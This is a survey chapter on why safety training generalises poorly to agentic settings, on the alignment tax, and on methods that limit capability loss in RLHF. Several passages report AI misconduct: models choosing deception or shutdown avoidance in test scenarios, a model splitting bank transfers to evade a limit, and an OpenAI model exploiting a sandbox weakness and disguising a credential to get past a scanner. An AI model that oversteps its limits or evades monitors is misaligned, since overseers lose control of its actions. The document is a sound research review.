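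In one test, a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the agent had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good conduct partly to a character named Claude. The model still misbehaved fairly often when the agent was called Claude, so the name can't explain all of the misbehavior.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of pretraining by building models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, and the versions differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The researchers then described situations in which an AI assistant could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down, and asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action. The table shows how often the base models chose the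 bad one.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra, showing misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra, showing well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the first model had only a weak tendency to choose well and the third had none on the first set of questions. The documents about well-behaved AI had the large effect, which extended to questions they did not cover.

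The difference between the models persisted after they all went through identical supervised fine-tuning and preference learning with DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had seen extra documents about well-behaved AI.

The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI ended up better behaved after post-training than the one trained only on web text, which a simple return to pretraining behaviour doesn't explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. They also note that their post-training safety data mostly covered misuse, such as toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas their test questions were about deception and seeking power. Missing coverage could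 therefore explain part of the remaining misconduct. The models were too small to use tools, so the experiment shows only which action they would choose in a described situation.

A third explanation is that alignment training changes very little. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment training mainly teaches it which style to use when answering people. Lambert's view that post-training draws out existing abilities is a milder version of this idea. If training on chats teaches only a polite style of answering, that style may not apply when the model issues commands to an email program.

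The advice experiment by Kutasov and colleagues gives evidence both for and against the hypothesis. Three million tokens would hardly be enough to teach ethics from nothing, so the model probably had the relevant knowledge already, as the hypothesis would predict. But the advice changed what the model did with tools, which a lesson in conversational style should not do. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) advise caution about claims that safety training changes a model's output without fully changing its internal representations. They regard these claims as hypotheses about particular models and methods, not settled explanations.

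### Is acting safely harder to learn than acting?

If missing coverage is the main problem, developers can add more agentic examples. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this may not be enough, because the safe way to do a task can change sharply when the task changes only a little. For example, sending a letter to everyone at a hospital takes almost the same steps as sending it to one manager, but it certainly needs confirmation, while the letter to the manager may not. A model that has learned to do one can easily do the other, but it can't infer from the steps that it should ask first.

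They make this precise for a simple system whose state $x$ changes according to $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Dw_t$, where $u$ is the controller's action and $w$ is a disturbance. Each task has its own best controller. The Lipschitz constant of this relationship, written $\mathrm{Lip}$, is the largest amount by which the best controller can change per unit of change in the task. Larger values generally make a relationship harder to learn from examples. An unsafe controller $K_{\text{unsafe}}$ does best under average conditions, and a safe one $K_{\text{safe}}$ does best against the worst possible disturbances. Under certain conditions on the system,

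$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

$R$ sets the penalty for acting, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the system's matrices align. With $\alpha = 1$, $\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\| = 1$ and $\|A\| = 0.05$, the safe relationship is at least 3.3 times as steep. Raising $\|A\|$ to 0.2 lowers this bound to 0.83, so the theorem no longer shows that safety is harder. In simulations, the safe relationship was consistently steeper, even where the theorem did not guarantee it.

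Slutzky and colleagues also trained a simulated drone and a language model to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. The language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, handled customer records in a simulated web browser. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without rules such as warning the user about an invalid email address. The table gives the difference between the student's actions and the teacher's, on unrelated scales for the two settings.

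| Setting | Teacher | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Safe, avoids dangerous areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Drone | Safe, copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Drone | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The language model copied both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new tasks its error grew by 9.4 with the safe teacher and 1.1 with the unsafe one. The safe teacher had the rules in its prompt, while the language model was given only the task, the web pages and its earlier commands. It therefore had to work out the rules from examples, which is harder than following written rules. The model was also very small, and Slutzky and colleagues tested only imitation. Their result resembles that of the first remedy in *Teaching Claude Why*, where copying good conduct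 achieved little. They did not test examples that include reasons, which worked for Claude.

### The same rules with and without tools

The comparisons so far were between models trained differently. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) compared the same models with and without tools. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B acted for a bank whose rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. In one example, the model was asked to transfer $2,000 as an internal correction. Without tools, it replied that this exceeded the limit, but with a transfer tool, it made two payments of $1,000.

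Across 1,500 tests, Llama never recommended breaking the rules when it had no tools. With tools, it broke them or tried to on 63% of ordinary requests, 85% of ambiguously worded ones and 12% of those presented as emergencies. Mistral never broke the rules on ordinary requests but broke them on 76% of ambiguous ones.

According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly without tools, but in the detailed results Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in 18% of requests involving arithmetic and 18% of emergencies. Its rate for emergencies was also 18% with tools, so tools don't always increase violations. The comparison is also uneven, because a model without tools can only suggest a forbidden transfer. Still, Llama's refusals in text clearly didn't predict what it did when it could act.

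The study used two older models and one kind of task. Yu and colleagues did not compare the models with versions that lacked preference training, so their results show a gap between what the models said and what they did, but not what caused it.

### Staying within what the user allowed

Newer models have shown a related problem outside staged tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on a problem alone for very long periods. When this model met a technical restriction, it often kept looking for a way past it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

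In one case, a model was improving a method for training small language models for a public contest. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment that should have kept it from reaching outside. The small chat models studied by Li and colleagues made a similar mistake when they obeyed a later request to reveal information the user had asked them to keep private.

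In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran. It openly explained that it did this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the outcome is not. This is a serious problem for preference learning, in which people usually compare answers they can read in a few minutes. To label this behaviour correctly, an annotator would have to follow hours of actions and know which restrictions applied. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people missed many errors even in a single short program.

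OpenAI suspended use of the model, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks. Keeping a persistent model within its instructions still depended partly on outside monitoring.

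The post doesn't identify preference learning as the cause. Forgotten instructions contributed, and rewards for finishing difficult tasks could also have encouraged the model to keep trying. The study by MacDiarmid and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of preference learning, because it measured agentic misconduct before and after chat-based RLHF. The misconduct in that study began when the model was rewarded for cheating on code, and RLHF removed only some of it.

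## The alignment tax: definitions and benchmark evidence

A model can get worse at some tasks while it learns to give answers that people prefer. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax. The term originally covered more than lost ability. Even in the narrower sense, the same model can have a large, zero or negative tax, depending on what researchers compare the model with.

### From any extra cost to lost performance

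According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, the phrase first appeared in an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a possible tension between an AI being competent and robustly trying to do what he wants. Yudkowsky had written about delay, as in his 2017 article "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), which is on the reading list in the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry.

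The *alignment tax* entry on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, defines the tax broadly as any extra cost of making sure a system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned one. The cost can be developers' time, computing power or lower performance. The performance loss can range from none, in which case nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to total.

The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time needed to make a pretrained model aligned enough to release. Suppose a company spends $2 million on annotators and releases its model three months late, but the model does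 as well as before on every test. The company has incurred a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax, but no performance tax.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) looked only at performance. They called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. For their simplest method, which required no training, they wrote 14 conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate, and placed them before each test question. They then compared the model's scores with and without the conversations.

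Prompting with the conversations made small models do significantly worse on two tests of Python programming, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. Models of every size scored slightly lower on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but changing the format of the questions affected scores much more than the conversations did. Askell and colleagues cautioned that more intensive alignment methods might reduce ability more than a prompt does.

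### The formula and the comparison model

In this narrow sense, the tax is a difference between two average scores. Let $s_k(M)$ be the score of model $M$ on benchmark $k$, with $K$ benchmarks in total. Then

$$\text{tax} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(M_{\text{comparison}}) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(M_{\text{aligned}})$$

A positive tax means that the aligned model scores lower. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to compare the aligned model with the model before preference training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score minus the safety-trained model's score.

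Whether RLHF appears to raise or lower a model's ability can depend on which model it is compared with. Ouyang and colleagues tested their InstructGPT models on SST, a set of 872 snippets to be labeled as positive or negative, where guessing would score 50%. The 6-billion-parameter version, trained with RLHF but without extra pretraining updates, scored 82.0% when the prompt contained no worked examples.

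| Comparison model (6 billion parameters) | Its accuracy on SST | Tax, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, given 15 worked examples | 93.0% | 11.0 |
| GPT-3, given no examples | 61.6% | −20.4 |
| Supervised model, given no examples | 88.8% | 6.8 |

The rows measure different things. The 11.0 is the gap between a score close to GPT-3's best and the trained model's score on a bare question. This comparison is partly unfair, because only GPT-3 had examples. When both had them, the RLHF model scored 88.0% and the tax was 5.0 points. The −20.4 is the benefit to someone who types only a question. GPT-3 did badly there largely because nothing in the prompt showed it what to produce; adding 15 examples raised its score by more than 30 points. The 6.8 comes closest to the ability lost to preference learning alone, because both models had already learned from demonstrations.

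A developer deciding whether to add a preference stage needs to compare the preference-trained model with the supervised model. A customer choosing between a base model and a chatbot needs a comparison with the base model, prompted with examples if the customer is willing to write them and without examples otherwise.

### Forgetting, refusals and training costs

A lower score doesn't show why a model did worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats the alignment tax and catastrophic forgetting as separate problems. In its account, forgetting destroys the information behind an ability, whereas the tax leaves the knowledge in place but makes it harder to trigger. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, treat the tax as a form of catastrophic forgetting.

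Worked examples can help show whether a model has lost an ability or has only become worse at using it without examples. DROP is a test in which a model reads a passage and answers questions that often require counting or arithmetic. Without examples, the largest GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the supervised model made from it scored 15.8. With four example passages, GPT-3 scored 35.3 and the supervised model 35.9. The supervised model could still do the task as well as GPT-3 when given examples, but had become worse at doing it without them. The small models that Askell and colleagues tested with a prompt can't have lost any ability either, because their parameters were unchanged.

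The terms are clearer if "tax" means the measured loss and "forgetting" means one possible cause of it. Sun and colleagues focus on a mechanism that resembles forgetting, but they also list data choice, a poorly specified objective, badly calibrated refusals, optimiser settings and benchmark sensitivity as possible causes.

Refusals also complicate the measurement. If a model refuses to answer a chemistry question about how a toxic gas forms, the refusal lowers its average score as much as a wrong answer would, even if the model could have answered correctly. The developer may have wanted that refusal, in which case the lost point is an intended result of training. If the question was harmless, the user has lost something, but the refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost any knowledge of chemistry.

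Only the broad definition of the alignment tax includes the expense of computing. Ouyang and colleagues report that the largest supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train and the largest InstructGPT took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. The reinforcement learning stage used about 1.6% as much computing as pretraining. That figure leaves out the contractors' pay and the researchers' time, though OpenAI reports that data collection and experimental runs cost only a fraction of what it spent on GPT-3. A developer pays these costs once per model, while a performance loss affects users every time they need the lost ability.

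### What InstructGPT lost

OpenAI noticed early in its work on InstructGPT that RLHF had lowered scores on public tests. Ouyang and colleagues single out SQuAD (finding answers in a passage), DROP, French–English translation and HellaSwag (picking the most likely continuation of a description). The table shows how the models with 175 billion parameters scored on those four tests and four others when given worked examples. Only the model in the last column was trained with the pretraining updates that OpenAI added to recover the lost performance.

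| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | RLHF alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (version 2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
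| RTE (whether a conclusion follows) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SST (positive or negative) | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| Average | 63.1 | 62.6 | 56.1 | 64.8 |

The model trained with RLHF alone had an alignment tax of 7.0 points relative to GPT-3. Nearly all of it appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Compared with the supervised model, the RLHF model scored 8 to 14 points lower on SQuAD, DROP, translation, QuAC and WSC, and less than 2 points higher on HellaSwag, RTE and SST. The loss on HellaSwag came from supervised fine-tuning, which lowered the score by 5 points before RLHF recovered some of it.

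These differences don't perfectly isolate the effect of the preference stage. The supervised model in the table was trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, but OpenAI started reinforcement learning from a version trained on them for two epochs with 10% pretraining data mixed in. That version may have had somewhat different scores.

Whether the finished InstructGPT shows an alignment tax depends on which benchmarks are averaged. On average, it scored 0.5 points below GPT-3 on the four that OpenAI singled out, but 1.6 points above it on all eight. That lead depends on RTE, which has only 277 questions. Without RTE, InstructGPT is 0.3 points behind. The averages also combine different kinds of scores, such as overlap with a reference text for translation and the share of correct answers for HellaSwag.

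Including examples in every model's prompt also hides some of the loss a user would notice. Without examples, InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 27.5, a gap of 12 points, compared with 2 points with examples. Most of the 12-point gap was already present after supervised fine-tuning.

The alignment tax also depended on the length of training. When OpenAI trained a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT for twice as long as usual, the model scored above GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP early in the run and slightly below it by the end. A single figure for the tax therefore applies only to the point at which training stopped.

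### Does the tax shrink as models grow?

Anthropic's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reported a more encouraging pattern. Small models did worse on a wide variety of tests after RLHF, which the researchers call a severe tax. But models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when tested without worked examples and did as well as before when given them. RLHF also improved the programming of models that Anthropic had first fine-tuned on code, presumably because it made them better at following instructions. Adding training on summarisation harmed neither the summaries nor the helpful and harmless behaviour.

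The large models' results fit the SST example. Worked examples in the prompt and RLHF both show a model what kind of output to produce, so RLHF's advantage disappears when the prompt already includes examples. On this reading, RLHF made the large models easier to use but not more able.

InstructGPT's scores don't follow the general rule, stated in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, that smaller models have a larger alignment tax. The table below shows the formula's results on the same eight tests. Every model was again given worked examples, and each InstructGPT model is compared with the GPT-3 model of the same size.

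| Parameters | Tax, RLHF alone | Tax, with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| 6 billion | 5.1 | −0.5 |
| 175 billion | 7.0 | −1.6 |

With RLHF alone, the tax grew with model size, but the larger models gained slightly when pretraining updates were added. The small models had less ability to lose, since GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 51.0 on these tests, compared with 63.1 for the largest. OpenAI also used a reward model with 6 billion parameters at every size, so its largest policy learned from a much smaller one, which could have increased the tax. Anthropic's tests and data were different as well. Size clearly matters in both sets of results, but whether it helps depends on how the models are trained.

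### Losses at the preference stage in newer models

A developer can miss a loss from preference learning by testing only the first and last models in a pipeline. One of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models lost over 20 points on strict instruction following during RLHF, but later stages more than recovered the loss, so the finished model showed no alignment tax on that test.

Kim and colleagues measured how DPO on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons affected two open models' average scores across five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, programming and school mathematics. Training on the full set of harmlessness comparisons lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average by 5.4 points, from 76.86 to 71.44, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's by 1.5 points, from 81.52 to 80.03.

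Kim and colleagues describe their comparison model as a pretrained model from before alignment, but both of these models are finished assistants that their developers had already trained on preferences. The figures therefore measure the ability lost in another round of training on old data, collected from other models' answers. Sun and colleagues start from the same two assistants, even though their formula subtracts from a pretrained model's score. Neither study shows how much ability Llama or Qwen lost in the original preference training. The results are more relevant to a company that downloads a released assistant and trains it on its own comparisons than to the original developers, because that company is in much the same position as these researchers.

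An average can also hide a severe loss on one task. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings, first with supervised examples and then with a form of DPO with an added term to keep the preferred answers probable. Yuan repeated the DPO stage with eight random seeds and compared each resulting model with the supervised model on three tasks of 160 questions.

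| Task | Required output | Present in the preference data? | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Company code, section and date, in a fixed format | No | −0.55 points |
| Tool call | The name of a tool and its inputs | Yes | −3.52 points |
| Routing | One of five labels, with nothing else | No | −30 points |

The average loss of 11.4 points isn't representative of any of the three tasks. A company using the model only for extraction would notice almost no change, but one using it to sort incoming questions would have to stop.

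About two-thirds of the preference pairs favoured analytical answers of around 200 words, while the routing task requires only a label, so it was the task least like what the training rewarded. Yuan reports this match but doesn't claim that it explains the losses, since three tasks are too few to establish a cause. No human judged the pairs. A language model made the worse analytical answers by removing numbers, dates and references and cutting the text short, and the worse tool calls named the wrong tool. The study tests what this kind of DPO does to a small model when the preferences are very easy to learn.

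Yuan's scoring method affected the results nearly as much as the training did. Partway through training, the average extraction score fell to 61.6% under a rule that required an exact match, because the model had started to write "1" where the expected answer was "Item 1", or the reverse. A scorer that accepted both forms gave 98.8%. Anyone using only the stricter rule would have reported a large alignment tax on an ability that was almost intact. Software that accepts only "Item 1" would still reject some answers, but that is much easier to fix than a lost ability.

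A small test can miss a real loss, so "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too weak. Claims that training did not reduce ability often overlook this. Yuan avoided the mistake by specifying in advance that an ability counted as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Extraction met this standard. The tool-call task lost less than 5 points on average but did not meet the standard, because its interval, calculated across questions, extended past the limit.

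Such checks are rare. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 highly saturated, meaning the best models score too close together for the test to separate them well. On a saturated test, a small gap may come from prompt wording or chance. Without an estimate of that uncertainty, no one can treat a drop like Qwen's 1.5 points as a loss of ability.

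### The incentive argument

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low tax because of what they expected people to do about a high one. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Aligning a model lowers its performance.
2. Developers and customers choose the model that performs better.
3. A high tax therefore leaves unaligned models in use.

Whether alignment lowers performance depends on what the customer wants from the model, so benchmark losses give customers a reason to avoid an aligned model only if they use the abilities the benchmarks measure. OpenAI's contractors strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to the kinds of requests customers sent, so a customer who wanted help with writing had no reason to go back to GPT-3, even if InstructGPT's translation score had fallen. But a company that only needs to route questions would prefer Yuan's supervised model to the one trained on preferences.

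Not everyone chooses an AI system for its performance. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes performance, cost and date, meaning how soon a system is ready. One example it gives is value learning, or training the most advanced AI systems to have human values. The article rates this approach as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but not very competitive on date, because it is probably harder to get right than the alternatives. A system built this way could have no performance tax and still lose to a rival released earlier.

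The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* explains why developers may undervalue precautions. Before a release, they can easily picture a faster rival or imagine that the precautions will prove unnecessary, but they may wish they had accepted the delay if a public failure follows. Developers sometimes give up performance or convenience for safety. OpenAI did so when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o and when it suspended a model that kept working around restrictions, both times after the problem had appeared.

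Even if a tax is high and developers care about performance, unaligned models need not win. Christiano's two responses, as summarised in EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, are to pay the tax or to reduce it. Paying it could mean persuading individual developers to accept the cost or helping groups of them to coordinate, so that no one loses customers by being careful. Reducing it means advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easiest to align, or making existing ones easier to align. (How far better training can prevent the losses is a question for later.)

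The evidence from InstructGPT supports this argument less well for future systems, which are the ones Ouyang and colleagues had in mind. Following instructions is a form of alignment that customers notice and pay for. They might not notice when a model hides its mistakes, since people in the study by Wen and colleagues approved more wrong answers after RLHF than before. If preventing that made a model slightly slower or less impressive, the developer would get little credit from customers in return. A low tax on helpfulness therefore doesn't imply a low tax on properties that users can't easily check.

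### Can the tax be negative?

The tax is negative if an aligned model scores higher than its comparison model. Even a developer who cared only about profit would then adopt the alignment method. Examples include Anthropic's large models, the programming results with prompts, and InstructGPT. Contractors preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3, so a customer could get better answers from a model that was less than a hundredth of the size and far cheaper to run.

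The strength of this case depends on what "aligned" includes. If it includes being helpful, training for helpfulness will almost inevitably make a model more aligned and more useful, because a model that ignores requests is neither. Losses in usefulness are more likely to come from the rest of alignment, such as declining to help with harmful plans. A comparison with a base model combines those losses with the gains from helpfulness.

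Suppose a base model scores 60 on a set of tasks, a version trained only to be helpful scores 72, and a version trained to be helpful and harmless scores 70. The last version has an alignment tax of −10 relative to the base model and 2 relative to the helpful-only version. The second comparison is the relevant one for a developer that wants to sell the most useful model, because it could have trained for helpfulness alone. Anthropic found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, both in the preference models that scored answers and in the policies trained with them, although larger preference models did better on both.

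Even a justified refusal leaves the person without the answer they wanted. Some methods also need more computing or time. Askell and colleagues put 14 conversations, totaling 4,600 words, in front of each request. These took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens their models could read at once and required extra computing for every answer. They then trained a model to behave as if the conversations were there, which made including them unnecessary. Contractors preferred the original, prompted version about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence of a small loss in quality. An agent also takes longer to act if it considers whether each action is ethical as well as whether it will work.

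Safe systems can still be harder to build than dangerous ones even when the performance tax is negative. RLHF can make a model more useful and leave much of the safety work undone. A developer who uses RLHF but skips that work will finish sooner than one who does both, so the delay Yudkowsky wrote about in 2017 can persist even when every benchmark score goes up.

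## Why abilities are lost in alignment training, and how far the loss can be prevented

Many of the same parameters in a language model affect how well it translates French, how accurately it counts the goals in a match report and how politely it answers, so an update that improves one of these can damage another. Researchers have studied this loss, called catastrophic forgetting, since at least 1989.

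The damage depends on how the gradients line up. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, and training takes small steps the opposite way. Let $g_{\text{pref}}$ be the gradient of the preference loss and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient of the loss on an older task. A step of size $\eta$ against $g_{\text{pref}}$ changes the older loss by about

$$-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{old}},\, g_{\text{pref}}\rangle$$

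A preference-training step improves both tasks if the inner product of their gradients is positive, but makes the older task worse if it is negative. In a model with two parameters, suppose the older task has gradient $g_{\text{old}} = (1, 0)$ and the preference task has gradient $g_{\text{pref}} = (-0.6, 0.8)$. A step of size 0.1 lowers the preference loss by 0.10 and raises the older loss by 0.06. The next step doesn't correct this, because preference data contain few or no examples of the older task.

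### Erased, or only harder to bring out

When loss on an old task rises, training may have erased the ability, so that no prompt would bring it out, or the parameters may still support it while the usual prompt now triggers something else. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work proposing that a fine-tuned model can respond to a prompt as if it called for a different task, in which case a well-chosen prompt restores its performance.

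Putting worked examples in the prompt is one way to test whether training has damaged an ability, as the DROP scores showed for the supervised version of GPT-3. Even with examples, the version trained with RLHF alone scored 7.5 points below GPT-3 on DROP. This is some evidence that the training did damage the ability, although a different prompt might have worked better.

Brief retraining is a stronger test, because a model should relearn an ability it still has much faster than it learns a new one. If 200 sentence pairs restore a model's French, and a similar model that never knew French needs 200,000 to reach the same level, most of the ability was intact. The comparison model is essential, and the test sentences must differ from the retraining ones. Chen and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which a little retraining restored forgotten behaviour or abilities.

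Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that most of the loss after fine-tuning came in tests where the model has to write an answer, such as code, a mathematical solution or a refusal. Multiple-choice scores for knowledge and common sense held up comparatively well. The model may therefore have kept its knowledge but become worse at producing a usable answer. But the two groups of tests also cover different abilities, so Joshi and colleagues suggest asking the same questions in both multiple-choice and written-answer form.

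### Mixing pretraining text back in

OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT, PPO-ptx, adds ordinary pretraining text to the RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The first part is the reward minus the KL penalty. In the second part, $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this part. If an update towards higher reward makes such passages less probable, the second part pushes the parameters back.

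At 175 billion parameters, adding pretraining text more than made up the average loss on the eight public tests described earlier, but the score on DROP was still about 2 points below GPT-3's, and the score on French–English translation about 3 points below. The added text did little harm to alignment, since contractors liked the answers about as much with it as without it. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the method could also bring back undesirable behaviour found in the pretraining text.

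Strengthening the KL penalty was a simpler option, but even at 100 times its usual strength, performance on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Using GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results, so the ability already lost by the supervised reference model was not the main problem.

A more likely reason is that the penalty compares the policy with the reference model on answers to customers' prompts, where the policy has to change to increase the reward. Few of those prompts resemble a DROP passage. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a penalty measured on the current task prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. The limit it derives on the loss for an earlier task depends on the KL divergence measured on that task's own text. The pretraining term in PPO-ptx is at least computed on text of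 the older kind.

### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

Most people who fine-tune an open model don't have its pretraining data. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to limit the loss of ability without it. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on shared ChatGPT conversations and then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, the model generated several answers per prompt and was trained on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

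The most effective remedy was to average the parameters of the models before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Suppose one parameter goes from 1.0 to 0.6 during RLHF and another from 0.2 to 1.0. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the averaged model has

$$0.75 \times 1.0 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.90$$
$$0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 1.0 = 0.40$$

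Averaging the two models can avoid more than half of the damage to old tasks while keeping more than half of the reward gain. For example, if the damage grows with the square of the distance from the first model, and the shortfall in reward grows with the square of the distance from the second, the halfway model avoids 75% of the damage and keeps 75% of the gain. Real models may not follow these curves.

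In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, averaging still lowered reward somewhat, but it gave a better trade-off than nearly every alternative, including stopping early, penalising parameter changes and training only a small set of added parameters. It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed text was four times the size of the RLHF data. That text was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining corpus.

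The best value of $\alpha$ differs between layers. Averaging the lowest layers improved both the reward and performance on the older tasks, perhaps because those layers represent words in ways that every task uses. Heterogeneous model averaging therefore divides the network into a few blocks, assigns each its own $\alpha$, and searches for the values that produce the most reward without increasing the overall loss of ability. Lin and colleagues report that this method improved the trade-off between reward and ability on OpenLLaMA-3B with several training methods, and on Mistral-7B, where GPT-4 and an open preference model judged the answers.

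Averaging two finished models can only produce a model somewhere between them. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*. Benchmark scores recovered to slightly above the supervised model's, but scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two tests of chat quality, dropped significantly. Strengthening DPO's KL penalty produced the same kind of trade-off.

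They therefore merge at every training step. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the update that preference training would make, and $\tau$ the whole change that supervised fine-tuning had made to the pretrained model. One version of the method takes the step

$$\theta_{t} = \theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta\theta) + \alpha\,F(\tau)$$

where $F$ keeps a random share of the entries and sets the rest to zero. Each step goes partly towards higher reward and partly in the direction of the earlier fine-tuning. The second part doesn't shrink as training goes on, so $\alpha$ has to be small. With $\alpha$ at 0.0001 and every entry kept, 1,000 steps would add a tenth of the original fine-tuning change.

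Lu and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested this on Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, using about 61,000 preference pairs. They report higher chat scores and better results across 12 benchmarks, so the method does not appear to weaken alignment. But GPT-4 ranked the training pairs, and the chat tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, also use language models as judges, so people might not have seen the same improvement.

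### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Gradient projection acts directly on the conflict between gradients. Sun and colleagues compute gradients on small sets of general data, such as reasoning and coding examples, and combine them into a matrix $U$ whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one. They then subtract from each safety gradient $g$ the part that lies along those directions:

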